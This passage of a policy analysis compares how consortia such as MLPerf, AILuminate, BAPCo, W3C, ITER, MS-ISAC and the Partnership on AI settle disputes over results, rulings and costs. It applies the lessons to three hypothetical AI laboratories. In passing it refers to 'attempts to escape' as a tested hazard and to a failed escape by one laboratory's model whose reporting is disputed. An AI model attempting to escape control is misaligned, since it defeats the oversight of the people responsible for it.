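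The difference makes sense because, before publication, all the entrants are together, can read the code, and have their own results at stake. Months later, they have gone back to other work and a reversal would embarrass a company in public, so a neutral report is worth the extra time. The investigator resembles an expert making a finding, but the finding is not binding. The chairs decide, and the rules do not expressly require them to be free of conflicts of interest.

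Under the two thresholds, an entrant can insist on correcting a 3 per cent error in C's result before publication but has no ground to object to it afterwards. This gives rivals a strong reason to check results carefully during the review and report errors in time. If they miss the error, customers may go on relying on a result that is 3 per cent too good.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set out a separate procedure for disputes about advertising, for example when a company compares results from incompatible versions of a test. Anyone may complain, including outsiders. The executive director and the relevant chairs try to reach an agreement with the company, and if they fail, the working group can vote. The company has to take down the offending material within three business days of a report from MLCommons. Penalties can include a public statement, a ban on future submissions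 for review and a permanent mark against the results.

These penalties matter to members because MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark. Only members and approved test partners may submit results for review, and anyone else must label an MLPerf score as unverified. A chip maker that resigned after losing a vote would therefore lose the right to an official score. An AI safety consortium could give its members a similar reason to stay if customers came to value its name on an evaluation.

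### AILuminate, where the rivals do not vote

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, which has a different published procedure. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in each language, divided equally among 12 kinds of hazard, such as child sexual exploitation. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, based mostly on how it compares with reference models that are among the safest of the smaller, openly available ones.

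MLCommons accepts that its judging models make mistakes, but thinks it uses enough prompts to limit the effect. A developer that disagrees with its grade can email MLCommons. If the official grade differs a lot from the grade on a practice test, MLCommons will work with the developer to find out why. The developer cannot see the prompts its chatbot failed or use the judging models from the official test.

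A few mistakes could still change a chatbot's grade near a boundary. Suppose the reference model gives 120 harmful answers. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, so the upper limit is 180. With 184 it gets "Fair". If four of those 184 answers were wrongly judged harmful, the chatbot should have received "Good", but its developer could not identify the errors. The developer also could not respond by publishing its better practice score, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results.

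An MLPerf review would be hard to copy for a safety test with secret prompts. If rivals could inspect every failed prompt, they could train their own models on the prompts, and the test would lose its value. MLCommons therefore keeps the evidence and receives the complaints itself, which is closer to NIST's final authority over its consortium than to a vote among equals. Three laboratories that ran such a test could let an outside examiner look at the disputed prompts and report only whether the grade was correct, much as MLPerf's investigator reports to the chairs after publication.

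### Equal votes in BAPCo

In June 2011 three members left the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), a benchmark consortium. Two of them said they left because they had lost an argument about what its test should measure. The test, SYSmark, combined a personal computer's performance on office and media programs into a score. BAPCo's members included computer makers, disk makers and the rival processor makers Intel and AMD, and each member had one vote.

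AMD complained that SYSmark 2012 gave too much weight to some tasks, such as text recognition and file compression (Walton, 2011, *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*). AMD also wanted the test to reflect the graphics processor, which more and more programs were using. SYSmark 2012 included Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, although newer versions of both browsers that used the graphics processor were already available. AMD's marketing chief said that the company had been unable to "effect positive change within BAPCo" (Engadget, 2011, *AMD resigns from BAPCo consortium, denounces SYSmark 2012 benchmark*).

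VIA, a smaller processor maker, left for much the same reason. Nvidia, which makes graphics processors, confirmed its departure but gave Walton no reason for it. APH Networks' *Nvidia, Via Technologies Confirm Quitting BAPCo*, a repost of an X-bit Labs report, attributed Nvidia's departure to the same dispute, but the Nvidia spokesperson it quoted said only that the company had resigned.

BAPCo replied that AMD had voted for more than 80 per cent of the milestones in developing SYSmark 2012, and that the consortium had supported all of AMD's proposals. It denied AMD's claim that it had threatened to expel the company. It also accused AMD of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and said that market research had guided the choice of programs.

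The figures show less than they seem to. If there were 50 milestones, AMD could have supported 41 and opposed nine, including the weights. A member may also propose only what it expects to pass, and then a perfect record of success is no sign of influence. Still, the figures do count against the idea that the other members ignored AMD throughout the two years of development. The votes on the weights would have been much more useful, but BAPCo did not publish them.

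BAPCo named 11 remaining members. If AMD, Nvidia and VIA had been the only others, there were 14 votes, and a simple majority was eight. The three would have needed five more votes from the remaining 11, which included Intel. Most of the others sold computers, disks or software and made no processors of their own. Six were large computer makers that bought many of their processors from Intel, which may have made them reluctant to oppose it. But several also sold computers with AMD processors, and there is no public evidence that the six voted as a group.

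So AMD had an equal vote but probably not equal power on this question. A disk maker for which the result hardly mattered had the same vote as Intel and AMD. In a consortium of three laboratories, one would have the same problem as AMD if the other two always voted alike.

AMD had a stake in how realistic use was defined. Its new processors had better graphics than Intel's, so a heavier weight on graphics would have raised its scores, while a lighter weight benefited Intel. People use their computers differently, so no technical fact determines how much a spreadsheet should count compared with a video. An arbitrator could have checked whether the weights matched BAPCo's market research, but could not have settled whether "real-world" use meant what office workers did in 2010 or what they would do in 2012.

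MLPerf avoids much of this dispute by publishing a separate result for each test. A company can combine its results into one number if it explains the method, but MLCommons does not endorse that number. Three laboratories could likewise publish separate results for hazards such as cyberattacks, fraud and attempts to escape, and let readers decide which matters most. They would lose the single overall figure that the public finds easiest to understand. AILuminate publishes an overall grade as well as a grade for each hazard.

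Leaving freed AMD to criticise the test, and it called for a new consortium with an open benchmark. Its departure did not change SYSmark 2012, which BAPCo had just finished. It did hurt BAPCo, because Intel was now the only member whose processors ran ordinary Windows computers, and a buyer might reasonably wonder whether the test was Intel's. A threat to leave would have been more useful to AMD before the members settled the weights, when they could still have changed the test to keep AMD in the consortium.

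### How W3C replaced its Director with a council

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes technical standards for the web. It tries to decide by consensus, but anyone dissatisfied with a decision can file a formal objection, which W3C must address. For most of its history, its founding Director, Tim Berners-Lee, made the final decisions. A council tried out this role for a couple of years under his delegation, and in 2023 W3C's members approved new rules that made the change permanent, according to W3C (2023).

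The council consists of the chief executive, the Advisory Board, which advises on W3C's management and procedures, and the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the web's overall design. W3C's members elect people to both groups. Those elected often work for member companies, so the council is not an arbitrator in the usual sense. But most people on the council normally have no direct part in the dispute, which makes it more independent than a vote among the disputing companies.

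An objection first goes to W3C's staff. W3C gives somebody who knows the subject up to 90 days to find a solution that satisfies both sides. If mediation fails, the mediator writes a report that presents both points of view and may recommend an outcome. The council can then try to broker an agreement itself. If it can't, it either overrules the objection, and the original decision stands, or upholds it, which cancels the decision and means the original group has to try again. The council may suggest a better solution but cannot impose one.

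The objector has to make the case at W3C. If an objection says only that a standard is "bad for privacy", the council will not do the research itself. W3C gives several reasons, including speed and the fear that companies would otherwise bring everything to the council. Unlike MLPerf's committee, the council also publishes the reasons for its decisions.

The council decides by consensus if possible, and its chair calls a vote if not. For such bodies, fantasai, who has chaired the group that revises W3C's rules, proposed defining consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection. Under that definition, one stubborn council member could force a vote but not block a decision. When all potential members agree with the staff's recommendation, they can adopt it without further deliberation.

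Conflicts of interest are harder to handle. A potential council member can give up the seat for a particular case or be dismissed by a vote before the council convenes. W3C's guidance relies more on including people with many different opinions than on removing people who have opinions. This is reasonable for technical opinions but less convincing when the council reviews its own members' work. W3C's *Minutes* (2023) record an October discussion about excluding members of the two boards from votes on their own boards' decisions.

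The question has come up in practice, because the council has since overruled objections to the *Ethical Web Principles* and the *Privacy Principles*, both of which came out of the Technical Architecture Group. Those rulings may well have been correct, but an objector who loses before a panel that includes the document's authors has an obvious complaint, which it would not have if an outside arbitrator had decided.

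By July 2026 W3C listed ten formal cases. The council had overruled the objection in five and upheld it in one, a case about retiring a standard for making devices vibrate. In three it had adopted the staff's recommendation without deliberation, and in one it had left the decision to the chief executive. One success in six full rulings does not show that the council is biased against objectors, because the staff settle some objections before the council rules, and a group that faces a strong objection has good reason to compromise.

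### One council case and one Director's case

W3C combined mediation with a ruling in a trial case about subtitles. Google, Apple and Mozilla objected to a new charter for the group that maintains standards for timed text. W3C usually requires two independent programs that correctly carry out each feature before it becomes part of a standard, but the draft charter seemed to allow a standard with only one. According to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023), two other members had similar concerns but had not formally objected, and the council considered the concern legitimate.

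Google reached an agreement with the group before the council formed. The council then suggested new wording, which the group adopted in two steps, and Apple withdrew its objection. Mozilla agreed with the conditions the new text was meant to express, but did not think the text showed that the group would keep to them. The council overruled Mozilla by consensus. It pointed out that W3C's staff and members would have another chance to insist on the usual practice before any standard became final.

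The same people first mediated and then ruled, which Farber and Katz advised against. The council's suggestion apparently helped Apple to settle, while Mozilla did not settle and lost. One case can't show which reaction is more common.

The council was also more lenient about time than MLPerf. Mozilla had filed after the members' review had closed, and the council accepted the objection anyway, on the ground that lateness does not make an argument wrong. That is fair to the objector and hard on the group, which had to wait. The stages took much longer than the draft rules allowed:

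| Stage | Expected limit, in days | Actual time, in days |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of the members' review to the start of forming the council | 90 | 215 |
| Forming the council | 45 | 37 |
| Reaching and publishing a decision | 45 | 144 |
| Total | 180 | 396 |

W3C spent part of the 396 days negotiating, and W3C (2023) also blamed other urgent work that arose because the consortium was becoming a separate legal entity. The process still took about 15 times as long as an MLPerf review takes from submission to publication. MLPerf entrants all want to meet a publication date, whereas an objector at W3C usually loses nothing by waiting and may even prefer delay to the decision it opposes.

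In another contrast, the council relied on its own earlier case. Mozilla had suggested moving the subtitle work to a less formal group if there was no prospect of several independent programs. The council replied, as it had in a 2022 case on devices and sensors, that requiring two programs at the start went too far. Published reasons make such consistency possible and help later objectors predict a ruling, so a group facing the same objection can decide sooner whether to settle or stand firm.

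The Director had faced a related question in 2022, in a dispute over decentralised identifiers, which let people and organisations identify themselves online without a central registry. Three organisations, including Google and Mozilla, objected to the standard. According to PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*, Google argued that the core standard was useful only with separate "methods", each of which needed its own specification.

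On 30 June 2022 the Director overruled all three objections. W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) said he had considered input from the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group. The identifiers became an official standard on 19 July (W3C, 2022). A message in W3C's *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* said the Director was "probably mistaken" about how well the existing programs worked together, because nobody could write compatible programs using only the proposed standard and the documents it relied on.

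Both disputes were about how much proof a standard needs, and both ended with an objector overruled. The subtitle group changed its text along the way, while the identifier standard went ahead over the objections. New wording could satisfy Google and Apple on subtitles, but the objectors to the identifiers wanted specifications that did not yet exist, so the council should not get credit for the difference. A council's clearer advantage is that it can outlast its members. People accept a founder's ruling partly because of who the founder is, and no successor would have had Berners-Lee's standing.

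Neither kind of ruling could make a browser maker adopt a standard. Google, Apple and Mozilla make the browsers most people use, and any of them can leave out a feature it dislikes. A small member has the same right to object, but it can't resist in this way if it loses. C could resist a ruling on the failed escape as the browser makers can, because only C's engineers could write the report.

A, B and C could not staff a council like W3C's from their own organizations, because with only three members, everyone is either a party to the dispute or a close competitor of a party. They would need to appoint several people from universities, security firms or government institutes, for fixed terms and before any dispute arises. They could keep W3C's order of mediation, suggestion and ruling, but would do well to use MLPerf's schedule.

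## Cost disputes on record: ITER, MS-ISAC and the Partnership on AI

A dispute over costs goes on until somebody finds the money, whereas a vote can end an MLPerf dispute because the losing company only has to correct or withdraw a result. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in the south of France, has had several cost disputes. Two smaller cases come from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which American state and local governments warn each other about cyberattacks, and from the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies and non-profits. No arbitrator seems to have ruled in any of these disputes.

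### How ITER divides its costs

ITER's members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs and the other six about 9 per cent each. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share is due to fall to 34 per cent, while Japan and the United States will pay 13 per cent each and the other four 10 per cent each. Europe has reason to pay more during construction because the site is in France and much of the work goes to European firms.

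ITER is an imperfect example of a consortium of equals because one member pays five times as much as any other. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes the members' voting rights depend on the question. The governing Council must be unanimous to set the total budget or change the cost shares. On most other matters, including the annual budget, the members first seek consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions.

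The Council's rules of procedure set the exact voting weights. If the weights matched the cost shares and a simple majority decided, Europe would win with the support of any one partner, and the other six could outvote it only by all voting together. If members joined a proposal one at a time in random order, as in the Shapley calculation, Europe's vote would complete the majority five times out of seven, giving it about 71 per cent of the voting power for 45 per cent of the cost. However, each member has a veto over the total budget, which has been the issue in ITER's big overruns.

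ITER's members make most of their contributions in kind, by supplying parts of the reactor and lending staff, and pay the rest in cash. The founding documents give each part an estimated value, and the members' shares are calculated from these values, not from what the parts eventually cost. Each member must deliver its parts whatever they cost to make (European Commission, 2010). If South Korea promised a part valued at €100 million and it cost €160 million to make, Korea would pay the full €160 million and get credit for €100 million.

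This gives members a reason to control their own costs, and nobody has to check their bills. A, B and C could use the same method for C's idle machines, which are worth 0.4 or 1.5 a year depending on who does the calculation. They could agree on a credit of 1 and keep it even if the price of electricity or computing changes. But the method is unfair if someone else causes the extra cost, for example if ITER's central staff change the design of a part after a member has promised to build it. In 2015 ITER set up a reserve fund to help pay for such changes.

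### The overrun of 2010

When the members signed the ITER Agreement in 2006, they relied on a 2001 estimate that construction would cost €5.9 billion. Europe expected to pay €2.7 billion, with €1.7 billion in kind and €945 million in cash, according to World Nuclear News' *Iter parties agree new funding*. EU governments learned in late 2008 that the costs would be much higher. A European Commission staff paper (2010) listed the main causes, starting with a need for additional and more complex equipment.

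By March 2010 the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER had put the European bill at €7.2 billion, made up of €6.6 billion for construction and about €650 million for the agency's own running costs and other activities. France, as the host country, would pay €1.3 billion and Euratom the other €5.9 billion.

The Commission published the figures in May and asked EU governments and the European Parliament for the money. The most urgent need was €1.4 billion for 2012 and 2013. The Commission suggested either raising the EU budget ceiling or having EU countries pay directly, and it wanted a cap on the total. Europe's partners could do little until the EU had decided.

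Leaving would also have been expensive. According to Elektor's *ITER project jeopardised by European indecision* (2010), the Commission warned that pulling out might cost the EU €4.5 billion. If that figure covered everything Europe stood to lose, leaving would have saved only €2.1 billion of the €6.6 billion, and Europe would have paid the rest without getting a reactor. The Agreement also gives every member except the host, Europe, a right to withdraw. Europe therefore had a poor alternative to staying, but its partners also had a poor alternative to keeping it, since they could hardly finish the reactor without the member responsible for 45 per cent of it.

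In June 2010 the ITER Council met in China but failed to agree on funding because the Europeans were still debating (Griffith, *Approved! Council gives project green light to proceed*, 2010). EU governments accepted the higher contribution on 12 July (Agence Europe, *EU seeks agreement on funding of ITER*, 2010). The Council then held an extraordinary meeting and, on 28 July, approved a new baseline, the project's official schedule and cost. The vote was unanimous, and the decision included a cap on costs (ITER Organization, 2010).

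The members kept their percentages, applying the proportional rule for overruns to estimates, so everyone's expected contribution rose with the total. *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010) put the other six members' contributions at about €1.4 billion each. Contributions in kind made the total hard to determine, so Physics Today's *Green light for ITER* (2010) scaled up Europe's €6.6 billion to reach nearly €15 billion. The European Parliament's *European Joint Undertaking for ITER and the Development of Fusion Energy* gives roughly €19 billion for the estimate that followed the design review.

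The dispute ended with an agreement and a demand for savings. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, Europe capped its contribution at €6.6 billion, which left about €600 million in cuts to find. The group also reported that the EU planned to take the €1.4 billion from other research programmes, which annoyed some scientists.

The seven members reached their agreement within three months of the Commission's request, but the EU, the largest member, took more than another year to find the money it had promised. In November 2010 its governments and the Parliament failed to agree on a budget for 2011, which put the rescue in doubt again (World Nuclear News, *Iter budget on hold again*, 2010). They settled on €1.3 billion for 2012 and 2013 only in December 2011. Much of this came from room left in the EU's 2011 budget, including the part for farming.

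### What a third party could have done for ITER

Under the Agreement's article on disputes, the two sides first consult each other. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of the Council to mediate. If the chair comes from a member involved in the dispute, a representative of an uninvolved member mediates instead. The mediation meeting must start within 30 days and end within another 60. The mediator then recommends a solution after consulting the members outside the dispute. If the two sides still disagree, they may agree on another procedure, such as arbitration, but neither can force the other to accept one.

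Mediation by an uninvolved member could work well when two members quarrel over a late delivery. It works badly for a cost overrun, because every member's bill depends on the result and so no member is uninvolved. A, B and C would have the same problem in their cost dispute and would need an outside mediator.

Arbitration would probably not have helped in 2010 either. Europe accepted that it owed its parts of the reactor, so an arbitrator could only have confirmed that obligation. Europe had not settled whether the money would come from EU countries, the EU budget or other research programmes, and ITER's other members had no say in that.

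Europe could also have asked for a smaller share, but any of the other six members could have vetoed the change. On a total cost of €15 billion, cutting Europe's share from 45 to 40 per cent would have saved it €750 million and cost each of the others €125 million. Two members could also have swapped parts if each could make the other's more cheaply. The Agreement allows this if the members concerned consent and the overall shares stay the same.

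ITER's members could also have chosen to build a smaller reactor. They had scaled down the design in the late 1990s, replacing an earlier one with one that would cost roughly half as much. The United States left the project during that period and returned in 2003.

Leaving has since become harder. Any member except the host can withdraw once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its whole contribution to construction. The United States stayed but fell behind on its cash contributions in the later 2010s because Congress did not provide enough money. Three laboratories would be unlikely to accept a ten-year commitment in a field that changes so quickly, and the American arrears suggest that even such a commitment does not guarantee payment on time.

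ITER's costs and schedule have changed twice more. After a review in 2016, the members planned to start the reactor in 2025 and complete the project in 2035. In 2024 the management proposed another baseline, with research starting in 2034 and fusion with the intended deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. It estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion. This increase also falls under the unanimity rule for the total budget, and it is unclear whether all seven governments had committed the money by the autumn of 2026.

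ITER's rule for budget adjustments would suit a smaller consortium. When the Council sets the total budget, it also sets a range for later adjustments, and annual updates within that range do not need unanimity. A, B and C could set the facility's budget at 15, let two votes approve up to 16.5, and require all three for anything higher. They would not have to negotiate every small increase, and C could still veto a large one. Companies can usually approve a payment faster than the EU can amend its budget, so they would probably face shorter delays than ITER has.

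### MS-ISAC after the federal money ended

For more than 20 years, members of MS-ISAC had no reason to argue about its costs, because the federal government paid for most of its services and membership was free. On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and help after attacks. The cut was $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The rest of the federal money ended on 30 September.

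The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, paid to keep the services going, which by its own estimate took about $1 million a month. It introduced membership fees on 23 June 2025, according to its page *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*. States and cities therefore had about three months to find the money, and some had already passed their budgets for the year.

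MS-ISAC bases each member's fee on its annual operating budget, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Members are therefore charged by what they can afford, whereas NIST's consortium charges all its members the same. Security Careers Help's *A Double Blow to America's Cyber Defense* puts the MS-ISAC fee at about $1,495 a year for small districts and up to tens of thousands of dollars for larger governments. The site is a weak source, so these figures are only a rough guide.

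Organisations that joined before September 2025 received 18 months of membership for the price of 12, and their price would not rise if the remaining federal funding ended. Those that joined later faced higher fees. The Center for Internet Security promised to involve MS-ISAC's Executive Committee in revising the prices if federal funding returned, but there is no sign that members voted on the original fees. In practice, a member that thought its fee was too high could pay it or leave.

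MS-ISAC's membership fell by about 70 per cent after its federal funding ended, from 18,574 that day to 5,618 in mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained, a somewhat higher share than for the membership as a whole. John Gilligan, the chief executive of the Center for Internet Security, called this a "huge success" given the short notice.

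States gave different reasons for leaving MS-ISAC. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure also cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. A discount or delayed payment might have solved Washington's problem. Kentucky may have had a good enough alternative, in which case only a much lower price or a better service would have kept it.

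Security Careers Help cites an MS-ISAC poll in which 83 per cent of members said they could not easily find an alternative. The poll does not show that most would have paid, because it asked about the value of a service that was still free, and the most committed members may have been the most likely to answer. A, B and C would learn more about the value of a free service by asking each member to sign a promise to pay if the funder left.

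Departures also make it harder to keep fees low, because warning 5,000 members about an attack costs about as much as warning 18,000. If MS-ISAC split a $12 million annual budget equally, each member would pay about $650 with 18,574 members and about $2,140 with 5,618. The higher fee could drive out more members. MS-ISAC avoided part of the increase by cutting staff, automating tasks and continuing to use its parent organization's money. Its leaders say the quality of its threat information has not suffered, although the amount of data it collects has dropped slightly.

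Non-members can still get some of the benefits without paying. The Center for Internet Security typically posts its advisories on its website within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and publishes other analysis after about two weeks. This is good for public safety but makes free riding easier. An AI consortium could give paying members its reports first, but even a three-day delay might be dangerous if a report warned of a serious fault in other laboratories' models.

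Some states dealt with the problem by paying for everybody in their territory. Eleven had statewide memberships in February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and 16 had them by the autumn. In June these memberships covered 2,895 organisations, more than half of the total. A town in such a state does not have to choose between paying and relying on its neighbours. The Center for Internet Security offers a few discounts to places without this help. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 had free or discounted membership.

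Federal grants might have paid some of the fees. At first the government barred local authorities from spending its cybersecurity grants on any MS-ISAC service. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which administers the grants, let them buy individual services but not bundled memberships, because it could not tell whether a bundle's price was reasonable. That restriction may not have lasted, since the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says grants can now pay for membership too. A consortium that hopes for public money would benefit from pricing its services separately from the start.

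Most members settled the cost question by leaving, and those that stayed accepted the fees. Members might have done better to negotiate while the federal government was still paying. For example, the states could have agreed to join if at least 30 of them did, which would have let MS-ISAC plan on a lower fee. The government could also have reduced its funding over several years. Senator Mark Warner has since proposed restoring the funding at $50 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. If it is restored, members will need to agree on what they would pay should it stop again.

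The same applies to AI safety work that depends on a foundation or a government. If a foundation paid for the facility that A, B and C share, they might agree on a formula fairly easily while none of them had to pay. If they waited until the foundation stopped paying, they would have the same dispute they have now, with less time to settle it.

### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI promotes responsible development of AI and has members from business, research and civil society. The search company Baidu joined in 2018 as its first Chinese member and left in 2020. Baidu blamed the high membership fee and its own financial difficulties, according to the newsletter item *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which relied on reporting by Wired. Wired estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, Baidu said it still shared the Partnership's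 vision and was discussing renewing its membership.

Many observers suspected a political motive. Relations between the United States and China were getting worse, and Baidu was the only Chinese company in a group led by American ones. That makes the suspicion plausible, but it is an inference from the timing, and Baidu did not give politics as a reason.

The size of the fee is slightly better evidence. Baidu had revenue of around $15 billion in 2019, so it could clearly have afforded a fee of $300,000, about 0.002 per cent of that. It could still have decided that membership was worth less than the fee, especially in a bad year when managers were looking for savings. Political tension could have contributed to that decision by making membership less useful, so the two explanations could both be true.

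The Partnership could have tested Baidu's explanation by removing the cost, as A and B could do to test C's objection to reporting. It could have offered a year's free membership or accepted staff time instead of money, but there is no public record of such an offer. Baidu could also have asked for a lower fee, and the renewal talks may have covered one, but Baidu left. An arbitrator could not have changed that, because Baidu did not claim that the Partnership had charged it more than the rules allowed.

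A departing member has good reasons to mention money even when it has other grievances. The claim that a fee is too high for a particular company is hard to disprove, and it offends former partners less than an accusation would. If C threatened to leave over $1.5 million a year, A and B should ask what else it was unhappy about, including the argument over its failed escape.

Each for-profit partner still makes an annual charitable contribution to the Partnership after the board has accepted the company as a member, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The current amounts do not appear to be public. Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropists 47 per cent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). With that mix, the Partnership can more easily survive the loss of one company's contribution, but it would face a problem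 like MS-ISAC's if its philanthropic donors withdrew together. The Frontier Model Forum relies on its member firms' fees for its operations, so it is more exposed to the departure of a single firm.

A few months after Baidu's exit, the digital rights group Access Now also left the Partnership. Its complaints, which a lower fee would not have addressed, were that the Partnership had not changed how its corporate members behaved and that civil society groups had a shrinking role in it.
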